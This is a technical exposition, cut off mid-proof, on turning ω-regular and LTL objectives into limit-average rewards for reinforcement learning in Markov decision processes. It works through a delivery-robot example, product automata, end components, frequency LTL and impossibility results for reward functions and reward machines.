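# Average-reward and limit-average formulations for learning ω-regular objectives

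## Temporal objectives, Markov decision processes and long-run average reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each step. Its standard algorithms maximise either a discounted sum of rewards or their long-run average. Many tasks do not come with rewards. For example, the requirement that a robot keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs is a condition on the robot's entire behaviour, which either meets the condition or violates it. Temporal logic, a notation developed in program verification, expresses such conditions exactly, and those that a finite automaton can check are called ω-regular objectives. An average-reward formulation replaces such an objective with rewards, with the aim that any policy with the best long-run average also has the best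 chance of meeting the objective. Whether a given choice of rewards achieves this is a mathematical question that requires some definitions to state.

### A robot and its objectives

As an example, a delivery robot starts in the lobby of a building, and its work is upstairs, where there is an office and a charger. Taking the stairs uses one time step, but half the time the robot falls into the stairwell and never gets out. A ramp takes 30 time steps and is safe. From the office, the robot can either work for one time step and stay there or drive to the charger, from which it can only return to the office.

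The usual model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a finite set of actions A and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The robot's MDP has 33 states: the lobby, 29 cells of ramp, the office, the charger and the stairwell. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the learner knows S, A and s₀ but not P. The learner instead has a simulator, possibly the real robot, that can perform an action and return the next state, or reset the system to s₀. In the continuing setting, the learner cannot reset the system and must learn from a single unbroken run.

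A policy maps each finite history to a probability distribution over the next action. A positional policy depends only on the current state, and a finite-memory policy also depends on a bounded record of the past. Fixing a policy determines the probability of every finite prefix of a run, and these probabilities together determine a probability distribution over infinite runs s₀a₀s₁a₁….

Objectives refer to states through labels. A labelling function assigns each state the set of basic propositions true there: o in the office, c at the charger, w in the stairwell, and none elsewhere. Every run then yields an infinite sequence of labels, and an objective is a set of such sequences. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) label transitions instead, so that an objective can also mention actions.

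Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes these sets with propositions, the Boolean connectives and a few operators. Xφ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before then. Fφ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and Gφ means that φ holds at every step from now on. So F o, "get to the office", is a reachability objective, and G ¬w, "never be in the stairwell", is a safety objective. Nesting F and G gives the two patterns that matter most for long-run behaviour, recurrence and persistence. Recurrence, as in GF c, means that at every step a visit to the charger still lies ahead, so the robot visits it infinitely often. Persistence, as in FG o, means that from some point on the robot stays in the office.

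The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that its run meets the objective. For each of these four objectives, the robot can achieve probability 1 by taking the ramp, but at most 1/2 by taking the stairs. No policy satisfies both GF c and FG o, because the robot is outside the office whenever it is at the charger. For X o, the stairs are the better route because only they can put the robot in the office after one step, so the best policy takes them and falls with probability 1/2.

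### Automata and the product

A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, reads one label per step and has a set of accepting transitions. It accepts a label sequence if some run on that sequence takes accepting transitions infinitely often. A set of sequences is ω-regular if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly that set, and every LTL formula defines an ω-regular set. The formula GF c needs only one state, with a loop that is accepting whenever the label contains c.

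Persistence is harder because no deterministic Büchi automaton, one with no choice about its next state, recognises FG o. If one did, it would have to take an accepting transition after finitely many steps on an endless string of o's. If we insert one label without o at that point and continue with o's, the sequence still satisfies FG o, so another accepting transition must follow after finitely many steps. Repeating this forever produces a sequence with infinitely many interruptions and infinitely many accepting transitions, so the automaton accepts a sequence that violates FG o.

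One solution is to use a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of sets of states, and it accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits Aᵢ infinitely often and Rᵢ only finitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise all ω-regular sets, and Le and colleagues use them. Two states are enough for FG o. The automaton is in the first state if the last label contained o and in the second if it did not. A₁ consists of the first state and R₁ of the second.

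The other option is to keep the Büchi condition and give up determinism. An automaton for FG o can stay in its first state for any length of time and then jump to a second, where every o is an accepting loop and any other label ends the run. In an MDP, the natural approach is to let the policy choose when to jump by giving it the jump as an extra action, but the policy has to choose without seeing the future. This works for some automata but not for others. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an automaton that accepts every sequence over the letters a and b but must predict the next letter at each step. If a fair coin produces the letters, the satisfaction probability is 1 because every run belongs to the language, but the probability of predicting every letter correctly is 0.

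Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good-for-MDPs if, on every MDP, the best probability of building an accepting run step by step equals the best probability of satisfying the objective. Deterministic automata qualify, as do suitably constructed limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make no more choices after taking an accepting transition. The jumping automaton for FG o has this form, and using it does not lower the best probability, because a policy can delay the jump until the robot has settled in the office. Every ω-regular objective has a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole treatment on this fact.

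The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. An action in the product is an environment action plus, where the automaton allows more than one, a choice of its next state. The transition probabilities come from P alone. A product transition is accepting if its automaton transition is accepting. A learner can run the product without knowing P, because the simulator supplies the environment transitions and the automaton is known.

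The objective F c ∧ FG o requires the robot to charge at least once and eventually stay in the office forever. When the robot is in the office, the right action depends on whether it has already charged, which is recorded in the product state but not in the office state. A positional policy on the product thus becomes a finite-memory policy for the robot, with the automaton as its memory.

### Where runs end up

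An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, that is closed and strongly connected. Closed means that none of these actions can lead outside the set, and strongly connected means that a policy can get from any state in the set to any other using only these actions. The robot example has four end components: the stairwell; the office with the action "work"; the office and charger with the moves between them; and the office and charger with both those moves and "work". An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it, and a state belongs to at most one maximal end component. Here the maximal ones are the stairwell and the whole upper floor.

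End components matter because of a 1997 theorem of de Alfaro, which *Revelations* (2024) restates. From any state of an end component, some policy stays in the component forever and, with probability 1, takes each of the component's actions infinitely often. Conversely, under any policy, with probability 1, the states and actions that recur infinitely often form an end component.

In a finite Markov decision process, the states and actions that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Suppose a run takes action a in state s infinitely often, and that this action leads to s′ with probability p > 0. The chance of missing s′ in n consecutive attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0, so with probability 1 the run also visits s′ infinitely often, and the set is therefore closed. It is strongly connected because the run eventually stays within the set and keeps returning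 to every state in it from every other. The argument holds however much memory the policy uses. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) draws the practical consequence that conclusions about infinitely many runs follow from an analysis of finitely many end components.

In the product MDP, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition (or, with a Rabin automaton, if it meets some Aᵢ and avoids the matching Rᵢ). With probability 1, a run satisfies the objective exactly when the end component formed by the transitions it takes infinitely often is accepting. The run must first reach that end component, so no policy can have a satisfaction probability above the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. A policy can attain this bound by maximising the probability of reaching one and, once inside, taking an accepting transition infinitely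 often. Hahn and colleagues add that a positional policy on the product is enough for both stages.

Both stages are necessary. For GF c, the upper floor is an accepting end component, and the ramp leads there with certainty. If the robot then works in the office forever, it never leaves this component, but it stays in a smaller end component consisting of the office alone, so it satisfies GF c with probability 0.

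Of the two stages, only arrival depends on the numerical values of P. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that the set of states from which some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, and that graph algorithms find this set efficiently. The remaining task is to maximise the probability of reaching it. Reachability is therefore the core of every ω-regular problem, and a reward scheme that cannot handle reachability is unlikely to work for other ω-regular objectives.

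### Discounted return and limit average

Let r₀, r₁, r₂, … be the rewards along a run. The discounted return of a policy weights them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

disc(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

The limit-average reward, also known as gain or mean payoff, is the long-run expected reward per step:

avg(π) = lim inf, as t → ∞, of (1/t) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁ ]

The definition uses the lim inf because a running average may not converge. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step of work and 0 for each step of driving between office and charger, and alternates between work and driving in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps. Its average is near 2/3 after each long block of work and near 1/3 after each long block of driving. This oscillation continues forever, so the ordinary limit does not exist. The lim inf exists for any bounded rewards and is the lowest value that the average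 keeps approaching, here 1/3. The lim sup would be 2/3.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses another variant, taking the lim inf along each run instead of applying it to expected averages, and notes that its results carry over to the lim sup. On a finite MDP, the variants agree for finite-memory policies. Such a policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, a random process with no choices left. With probability 1 the chain enters a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, and there the running average converges to a fixed number. The lim inf, lim sup and limit then coincide, whether one takes them before or after the expectation. Some optimal policy always has finite memory, as Kazemi and colleagues point out, so the optimal value does not depend on the variant either.

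How the best average depends on the starting state is determined by which states can reach which. An MDP is communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The robot's MDP is not communicating, since the best attainable average may be 1 from the office, but from the stairwell it is whatever reward the stairwell gives. MDPs with no restriction on reachability are called multichain. If the stairs are removed, the robot's MDP becomes weakly communicating. The lobby and the ramp are then transient under every policy, meaning that the robot passes through and does not keep coming back, and the remaining states communicate. If a lift is also added from the charger down to the lobby, the whole MDP is communicating. In both the communicating and weakly communicating cases, the best average is the same from every starting state, and learning algorithms often rely on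 this.

### From an objective to a reward

The simplest reward is a function R(s, a, s′) of the current transition. A reward machine is a finite automaton that updates its state u during the run, and the reward may depend on u as well as on the transition. An abstract reward machine reads only the labels, so the same machine fits any environment that uses the same propositions. For F o, a suitable machine has two states, "not yet" and "reached". It gives reward 0 in "not yet", moves to "reached" at the first o, and gives reward 1 at every step from then on.

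A reward for an objective is useful to a learner only if it can be constructed without knowing P. Alur and colleagues therefore define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable function that takes the states, actions, starting state, labelling and objective, and returns a reward specification. For every possible P, each policy that is optimal for the reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the objective. Not every policy that maximises this probability has to be optimal for the reward, and the optimal reward need not equal the satisfaction probability.

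Discounting fails this test even for reachability. Suppose the robot receives a single reward of 1 when it first reaches the office, with γ = 0.9. A first arrival at step k is then worth γᵏ, as Palasamudram and colleagues observe. The ramp, which always gets the robot there after 30 steps, earns 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. The stairs take one step but wreck the robot half the time, so they earn 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on average. A learner that maximises discounted return therefore chooses the stairs, even though the ramp never fails.

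In this example, a discount factor above roughly 0.976 makes the learner prefer the ramp. But if the stairs succeeded 99 times in 100, the ramp would still be the only policy with satisfaction probability 1, and γ would have to exceed 0.9996 for the learner to prefer it. Whatever γ the designer picks, the learner will prefer the stairs for some success rate below 1, and the designer does not know the actual rate because it is part of the unknown P. Kazemi and colleagues also note that as γ approaches 1, the learning algorithms converge slowly and can become unstable.

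The first theorem of Alur and colleagues rules out a cleverer reward than "1 at the goal". They take an MDP in which the first action is either quick or slow. The quick action leads to the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. The slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the system moves to the goal with some fixed probability at each step.

When p₁ = 1 and the system can never leave the waiting state, the quick action reaches the goal with probability 1 and the slow action with probability 0. Any valid discounted reward must therefore favour the quick action by some margin ε > 0. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all rewards together amount to at most ε/2. If the quick action instead fails with a very small probability, and the system leaves the waiting state with a probability so small that it is almost certainly still waiting at step t, the discounted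 returns hardly change and the quick action still has the higher return. But the slow action now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the quick action with probability below 1. No single reward can be correct in both cases, which differ only in P.

The proof doesn't require the reward machine to be finite, so the result also holds for rewards that depend on the entire history. A small modification proves the same result for safety. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, cite this obstacle as their reason for learning reachability probabilities directly, as the undiscounted case γ = 1, instead of looking for a discounted substitute.

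This argument does not apply to the limit average, which ignores any finite prefix. If all rewards lie between −R and R, changing the first n of them moves the t-step average by at most 2Rn/t, which goes to 0 as t grows. With the two-state machine for F o, the average is 1 on every run that reaches the office and 0 on every other run. A policy's limit-average reward is therefore exactly its satisfaction probability, which is 1 for the ramp, however long it is, and 1/2 for the stairs. The same holds for safety with a machine that gives reward 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Alur and colleagues conclude that reachability and safety both have optimality-preserving translations to limit-average reward, using abstract reward machines.

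Recurrence and persistence seem an even better match, since they too do not depend on finite prefixes. No finite stretch of behaviour, however bad, can violate GF c or FG o. Alur and colleagues left open whether limit-average reward machines could work for all of LTL.

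## What the average of an acceptance reward measures

The most direct way to turn an ω-regular objective into a limit-average problem is to give a reward of 1 for every accepting transition of the product MDP and 0 for every other transition. A run that violates the objective takes only finitely many accepting transitions, so its average is 0. Any run with a positive average therefore satisfies the objective. But the size of the average depends on how often the run takes accepting transitions, which doesn't affect satisfaction as long as it takes infinitely many.

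### Probability times frequency

A finite-memory policy π turns the product into a finite Markov chain, whose states record the environment state, the automaton state and the policy's memory. Let C₁, …, Cₘ be the recurrent classes of this chain, and let pᵢ be the probability that the run ends up in Cᵢ. Inside Cᵢ, the share of time that the run spends in each state z converges with probability 1 to a fixed number xᵢ(z). This is the ergodic theorem for Markov chains, on which *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also relies. If h(z) is the probability that the next transition from z is accepting, then accepting transitions occur in Cᵢ with long-run frequency

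fᵢ = Σ xᵢ(z) · h(z), summed over the states z in Cᵢ.

The steps before the run enters Cᵢ are finite in number, so they do not affect its average, which is fᵢ. Weighting each class by its probability gives

avg(π) = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₘfₘ.

With probability 1, a run in Cᵢ also takes every transition of Cᵢ infinitely often. It is therefore accepted if Cᵢ contains an accepting transition, which is the case exactly when fᵢ > 0. So

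sat(π) = the sum of pᵢ over the classes with fᵢ > 0.

The two formulas differ only in the factors fᵢ, but these can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the robot's objective is GF c, to visit a charger infinitely often, and it has to choose once between a ladder and a corridor. The ladder has a 0.6 probability of taking it to a dock where it can sit on a charger at every step; otherwise, the robot falls into the stairwell. The corridor always leads to a ring of ten cells, one with a charger, which the robot circles forever. The ladder has an average of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and a satisfaction probability of 0.6. The corridor has an average of 1 × 1/10 = 0.1 and a satisfaction probability of 1. A learner that maximises the average therefore chooses the ladder and fails with probability 0.4, even though the corridor would always satisfy the objective.

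Hahn, Perez and colleagues make the same point in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by comparing a policy that is certain to accept every ten steps with one that has a half chance of accepting at every step and a half chance of never accepting. They also give a small grid world in which the robot must visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. One action at the start guarantees this. Another leads to one of two green cells, reaching the first with probability p. Whenever p > 1/2, the policy with the best average takes this second action and is no longer certain to succeed. The objective has a deterministic Büchi automaton, so nondeterministic choices do not cause the problem. The same policy is also optimal for discounted return when the discount factor is close enough to 1, so the problem is not specific to averaging.

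Some guarantee does survive. Let σ be a finite-memory policy with the best average, let π be one with the best satisfaction probability, and let f be the lowest positive frequency among the recurrent classes that π can reach. Then

sat(σ) ≥ avg(σ) ≥ avg(π) ≥ f · sat(π).

In the example, f is 0.1, so the average-optimal policy must succeed at least a tenth as often as the best policy. This bound is nearly tight, because the ladder would still have the higher average if it held only 11 times in 100. The guarantee weakens as the ring grows, falling to 0.001 for a ring of a thousand cells. The same inequalities show that if the best average is 0, no policy has any chance of satisfying the objective.

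Changing the size of the rewards does not reliably fix the ranking. Multiplying all of them by the same constant multiplies every average by that constant and leaves the ranking as it was. Using different rewards in different places can work if the designer knows the frequencies. In the example, a reward of 10 at the ring's charger and 1 at the dock raises the corridor's average to 1, above the ladder's 0.6. But if one of the ring's other cells has a door that opens with probability 1/11 at each attempt, the robot needs 11 attempts on average to get through, a lap takes 20 steps instead of 10, and the corridor's average drops to 0.5. The learner then chooses the ladder again, even though the corridor still has a satisfaction probability of 1.

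Setting a larger reward to be safe creates the opposite error. With a reward of 100 at the ring's charger and a door that always opens, the robot earns an average of 10 once it is on the ring. If the corridor's floor gives way with probability 0.9, the corridor's average is still 1, so the learner prefers the corridor to the ladder, even though the satisfaction probability is 0.1 for the corridor and 0.6 for the ladder. The correct reward is inversely proportional to fᵢ, which depends on P, and the designer does not know P.

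The conflict arises only because the robot cannot reverse its choice. If it could always return from the ring or the stairwell and try the ladder again, it would reach the dock eventually, and the policy with the best average would also satisfy GF c with probability 1.

### Recurrence: accepted runs with average zero

For a policy with unbounded memory, the average can be an even worse measure of recurrence. Suppose a policy visits a state labelled a at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and avoids a in between. It satisfies GF a because it always visits a again. By step t, however, it has made at most log₂ t + 1 visits. After a million steps, it has made 20 visits and its average is 0.00002. In the limit, the average is 0, the same as for a policy that never visits a.

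A finite-memory policy cannot make its visits ever rarer in this way. As Kazemi and colleagues point out, if it visits *a* infinitely often with probability 1, it must do so with some positive frequency, which is the fᵢ of the decomposition. So if a finite-memory policy has an average of 0, the objective fails with probability 1. With recurrence, the average is at most the satisfaction probability for every policy, whatever its memory, because a violating run contributes 0 and a satisfying run at most 1.

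A deadline meant to remove the dependence on frequency can give an average of 0 to policies that satisfy the objective. Suppose a reward machine gives 1 at every step as long as the last visit to the charger, labelled c, was at most k steps ago, and 0 forever after the first missed deadline. Every run then averages 1 or 0. If each attempt to reach the charger succeeds with probability 1/2, the chance of k failures in a row is 2⁻ᵏ, which is positive, so an infinite run contains such a streak with probability 1. Every policy therefore has an average of 0, including those that satisfy GF c with probability 1. No finite wait proves that a recurrence objective has failed, so any rule for permanently stopping the reward can also stop it on a run that succeeds. Alur and colleagues use a related difficulty to prove that no reward machine that reads only labels works for GF b in every environment.

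### Persistence: violating runs with a high average

For persistence objectives, rewarding the label itself leads to errors in the other direction. Suppose the robot should eventually stay in an office forever, FG o, and receives a reward of 1 for every step in an office. It has two offices to choose from, and the choice is again final. The downstairs office has no socket, so the robot has to leave for one step in every ten to charge. The upstairs office has a socket, so the robot never needs to leave, but it reaches that office only with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in the stairwell. Choosing downstairs gives an average reward of 0.9 and a satisfaction probability of 0, while choosing upstairs gives 0.8 for both. Maximizing the average therefore selects the downstairs office, where the robot violates the objective on every run.

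Adding a penalty for being outside an office does not change which policy has the higher average. If the reward is R⁺ in an office and −R⁻ anywhere else, with both numbers positive, the downstairs policy averages 0.9R⁺ − 0.1R⁻ and the upstairs policy averages 0.8R⁺ − 0.2R⁻, so downstairs is always ahead by 0.1(R⁺ + R⁻). A policy with unbounded memory can even violate FG o while its share of time in the office tends to 1, by leaving the office at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

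According to Hahn and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) proposed rewards of this form. They took one pair of a deterministic Rabin automaton, rewarded its good transitions and penalised its bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, then for some pair and a large enough penalty the reward-optimal policies do so too. The counterexample to this claim is a square of four cells. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring corners are labelled g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The objective is to stay forever in g₀ or forever in g₁. The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is, and "go" moves it along the row with probability p and along the column otherwise.

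The best policy is to go once and then rest wherever the robot lands, which succeeds with probability 1. But a reward built from the pair for g₀ gives nothing for resting in g₁, so a robot that lands in g₁ gets a higher expected reward by going again, even though this may take it into the forbidden corner. With p = 1/2, its probability x of ever reaching g₀ from the start satisfies x = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 · x, so x = 2/3. By symmetry, the pair for g₁ also gives 2/3. Rewarding both labels would solve this example but not the general problem. In a building where the robot can move directly between g₀ and g₁, it could alternate between them forever and collect the full reward while satisfying neither half of the objective.

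### An exact reward for persistence

The jumping automaton for FG a removes all of these errors if each accepting transition gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. Jumping to the second, committed state is then a guess that a will hold from now on, and the first label without a permanently ends the reward. Kazemi and colleagues note that the automaton recognises exactly G a from the committed state and FG a from its initial state.

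A run of the product has three possible outcomes. If the policy never jumps, the average reward is 0. If it jumps and *a* later fails, the total reward is finite, so the average is again 0. If it jumps and *a* holds forever after, the reward is 1 at every step after a finite initial wait, so the average is 1. The average reward of a policy is therefore exactly the probability that it jumps and *a* holds forever after.

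In the downstairs office, the robot loses any bet within ten steps, so its average is now 0 even though it spends a high share of its time there. Upstairs, the robot can bet on arrival, and its average is 0.8. In the square of four cells, an automaton with one committed state for g₀ and another for g₁ lets the robot see where it has landed before betting on that label, which gives an average of 1.

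A policy may guess too early that a will hold forever, or never make that guess, even on a run whose labels satisfy FG a. Its average can therefore be lower than its probability of satisfying FG a, but never higher. Because the automaton is good-for-MDPs, some policy times its guess well enough for its average to equal the highest satisfaction probability any policy can achieve. A policy that maximizes the average therefore also maximizes the satisfaction probability.

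The automaton must be free to choose when to commit. A deterministic automaton that reads the same labels must allow recovery after every error, since FG a permits any finite number of errors. It can therefore never stop giving reward permanently, and a run with rare but infinitely many errors can keep collecting nearly the full reward.

### When the average equals the satisfaction probability

The persistence automaton is an instance of a general principle. Suppose that rewards are bounded and that, under every policy, with probability 1, the average reward along a run converges to 1 if the run is accepted and to 0 if it is not. Then every policy's limit-average reward equals its probability of producing an accepted run, because the t-step averages are bounded and so their expectations converge to the expectation of this limit, which is the probability of acceptance. A policy whose average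 reward is within ε of the best therefore also has an acceptance probability within ε of the best, and a learner's estimate of its average reward is also an estimate of its acceptance probability.

The two-state machines of Alur and colleagues for reachability and safety fit this pattern, since they give every run an average reward of 1 or 0. Neither machine requires the policy to guess, because an event in the environment triggers the change in rewards.

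The same idea covers every Boolean combination of reachability and safety objectives. For example, F c ∧ G ¬w requires charging at least once and never entering the stairwell. A machine can keep two flags, "has charged" and "has fallen", and give reward 1 exactly while the first is on and the second is off. Once on, a flag stays on, so the rewards change at most twice during a run, and the average is again 0 or 1. Recurrence is different because its accepting transitions keep alternating with other transitions forever, and no finite prefix determines the rate.

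Averages of 0 or 1 can still fall on the wrong runs. For example, the reward could be 1 at every step that the product spends in an accepting end component. A robot that works in the office forever and never visits the charger would then have an average reward of 1 even though it violates GF c. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* rejects the scheme for this reason.

The principle is also stronger than a correct translation requires. A translation is correct if no policy's average exceeds its satisfaction probability and if, for every policy, some policy has an average at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability. Le and colleagues prove both inequalities for their translation of general ω-regular objectives. The persistence automaton also satisfies them, so badly timed bets do no harm.

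### When frequency is the goal

The ladder is the right choice for some users. If each step on a charger represents a delivered parcel, an expected 0.6 parcels per step is better than 0.1, even at the risk of delivering none. De Alfaro (1998), in *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems*, lists throughput, average response time and mean time between failures as properties of this type, and argues that the formal specification methods of the time could not express them. GF c may also be too weak for what its author intended. A robot that charges at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies it, but a real battery would run out long before the twentieth visit.

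Frequency LTL lets a user state the required frequency explicitly. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) adds an operator Gᵖφ, which holds on a run if the share of positions from which φ holds has a lim inf of at least p. For p = 0.1, the corridor satisfies Gᵖc with probability 1 and the ladder with probability 0.6. For p = 0.5, the corridor's probability is 0 and the ladder's is still 0.6. The policy maximises the probability of reaching the chosen frequency, so a high frequency on some runs cannot make up for failure on others. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) studies the same type of criterion for several reward functions at once, using the probability that the averages along a run reach given bounds instead of their expected values.

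Forejt and Krčál's main example is a network service that sometimes has to shut down for one step of maintenance, during which it cannot answer queries. The formula GF m ∧ G⁰·⁹⁵(q → X r) means that maintenance happens infinitely often and that, for at least 95% of steps, any query that arrives gets a response at the next step. With 1 in place of 0.95, unanswered queries may still occur infinitely often, but their share must tend to 0. The controller then has to make maintenance ever rarer, which requires infinite memory. The user is therefore asking for the same kind of thinned-out schedule that made the average useless for recurrence.

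Frequency LTL is no harder than LTL on a Markov chain, where there are no choices to make. For each state t of a recurrent class, Forejt and Krčál compute the share of time xₜ that the run spends in t and the probability that φ holds from t. They multiply the two, add up the products over the class, and check whether the sum reaches p. This determines whether Gᵖφ holds in that class and leaves an ordinary LTL problem.

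The known algorithms for models with choices cover only parts of the logic. Forejt and Krčál can compute the best probability when every frequency bound is 1 and negation applies only to basic propositions. In *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU* (2015), Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský allow arbitrary bounds but no "until" inside G or Gᵖ. They translate a formula into a deterministic automaton whose acceptance condition combines Rabin pairs with bounds on long-run averages, and construct a policy in doubly exponential time. One of their specifications describes a server that learns at start-up whether it is a load balancer or a worker. As a load balancer, it must forward requests at once and eventually receive a confirmation, with frequency 0.99. As a worker, it must process them within two steps, with frequency 0.85. The whole formula must hold with probability 0.95. Earlier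 work had shown that a "frequency until" operator can make the synthesis problem undecidable even without randomness.

In *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties*, Baier, Bertrand and colleagues (2019) optimise the long-run frequency of a property φ instead of setting a threshold for it. This frequency is the share of positions on a run from which φ holds. For an MDP, they average the probability that φ holds from the current position, given the history and the policy's future choices.

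If φ is GF a, it holds either from every position of a run or from none, so its long-run frequency is 1 or 0 and the expected frequency equals the satisfaction probability. This applies to averaging the truth of GF a, not the occurrences of a. Only occurrences of a can serve as a reward, because whether GF a holds at a given step depends on the whole future. By the same reasoning, the long-run frequency of F a is 1 exactly on runs that satisfy GF a, and that of G a is 1 exactly on runs that satisfy FG a. Baier and colleagues show that for each of these properties, some memoryless policy is optimal and can be computed in polynomial time.

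Properties such as a U b behave differently because they can hold from some positions of a run and fail from others. On a run that repeats a, b, c forever, a U b holds from two positions out of three. If the system can linger in a, it can push this frequency to 1 by doubling the length of each stay, but no finite-memory policy reaches 1. With randomness, maximising the probability of a U b at every visit to a can lower the long-run average. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, the first of two actions moves to a, b or c with equal probability. The second always moves to b, but the system then gets stuck in a c-state for three steps on average. Always taking the first action gives a long-run probability of 0.5. Always taking the second guarantees a U b at every visit to a but gives only 0.4. The best policy counts consecutive visits to a, takes the first action on the first two and the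 second action on the third, and achieves 0.52.

The number of visits that the policy has to count grows with the average time in the c-state, and can be exponential in the size of the MDP's description. Baier and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for until properties and prove that deciding whether a given value is achievable is NP-hard. For the wider class of co-safety properties, which a finite prefix of a run can confirm, *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) relates the optimisation to the Skolem problem. This problem concerns linear recurrence sequences, and its decidability has been open for decades.

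## Why a fixed reward function or label-reading machine is not enough

The failures described so far belong to particular rewards, but three proofs show that, for whole classes of rewards, no choice of reward can avoid them. The classes differ in the information the reward may use: the current transition, the labels seen so far, or the full history of states and actions.

### Two runs with the same tail

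*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that a reward that depends only on the current transition is not always enough, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. Its example is a deterministic environment in which a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, the car can either drive on or turn off to the station, from which it can only return to the road.

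A policy that meets this objective visits the station once and then drives on forever. After the visit, it receives the reward for driving on at every step, so its average equals that reward. A policy that never visits the station receives the same reward at every step and has the same average. Either both policies are optimal or neither is. The reward function is wrong in both cases, because if both are optimal, an optimal policy violates the objective, and if neither is, no optimal policy satisfies it.

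The proof works only if the reward cannot depend on the past. A machine that reads only labels can handle "exactly once" with three states, "no visit", "one visit" and "more than one", by giving a reward of 1 per step in the "one visit" state. Kazemi and colleagues avoid objectives of this type by restricting their method to absolute liveness objectives, where a satisfying run still satisfies the objective after any finite prefix is added. "Exactly once" does not meet this condition because the prefix could contain an extra visit.

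Memory can also be necessary when finite prefixes do not matter. Suppose a robot's hall lies between a charger and a mailbox, each one step away, and the robot should visit both infinitely often. Any reward function gives one average for shuttling between hall and charger and another for shuttling between hall and mailbox. A policy that visits both gets a mixture of the two, which cannot exceed the larger. Shuttling forever to the side with the higher average is therefore optimal, but it violates the objective. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) state the general principle that some positional policy always has the best average, so a reward cannot be correct on a product where the objective requires additional memory.

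### A door that may never open

For GF c alone, a positional policy is enough and finite prefixes are irrelevant, so neither argument applies. A second proof by Le and colleagues shows that a reward function still fails if the designer does not know the probabilities.

In a version with the robot, the robot starts in a hall and has two actions. With probability p₁, "Climb" takes it to a dock, where it charges at every step. Otherwise it falls into the stairwell and stays there. "Try the door" leaves it in the hall with probability p₂. Otherwise the door opens, and the robot charges on the other side and returns to the hall, which takes two steps in all. Let x be the reward per step at the dock, v the reward per step in the stairwell, y the reward for finding the door shut and z the total reward for a successful trip through the door.

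First, let p₁ = p₂ = 1, so that climbing always works and the door never opens. Climbing satisfies GF c and averages x, while trying the door forever violates it and averages y. A correct reward function must therefore have x > y. (The published proof sets p₂ = 0 at this point, which must be a slip, because the door would then open every time.)

Now let both probabilities be slightly below 1. A robot that keeps trying the door gets through infinitely often with probability 1, and any policy that ever climbs risks the stairwell. Only trying the door forever has satisfaction probability 1. The averages, however, are

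avg(climb) = p₁x + (1 − p₁)v

avg(door) = (p₂y + (1 − p₂)z) / (2 − p₂).

As p₁ and p₂ approach 1, these averages tend to x and y. Since x > y, climbing has the higher average once the probabilities are close enough to 1, so the learner chooses it and gives up certain success.

As in the earlier example of the ring, a larger reward for the door only moves the point at which this happens.

This argument does not rule out a reward with memory. Once the door has opened, we know that p₂ is below 1, so a machine can give 1 for every later attempt, including failed ones. But the hall and the stairwell have the same labels, so the machine must read states to detect an attempt.

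### Rare visits and finite memory

Alur and colleagues prove that no abstract reward machine, however many states it has, works for GF b in every environment. They assume a finite, deterministic machine and, without loss of generality, rewards between 0 and 1.

The proof compares loops in the machine. A loop is positive if every label on it contains b, and negative if none does. For any positive loop and any negative loop, there is a deterministic environment in which the first action decides which of the two the machine ends up repeating. Only the positive loop satisfies GF b, so it must have the higher average reward. A finite machine has finitely many loops, so there is a smallest gap ε > 0 between the average rewards of positive and negative loops.

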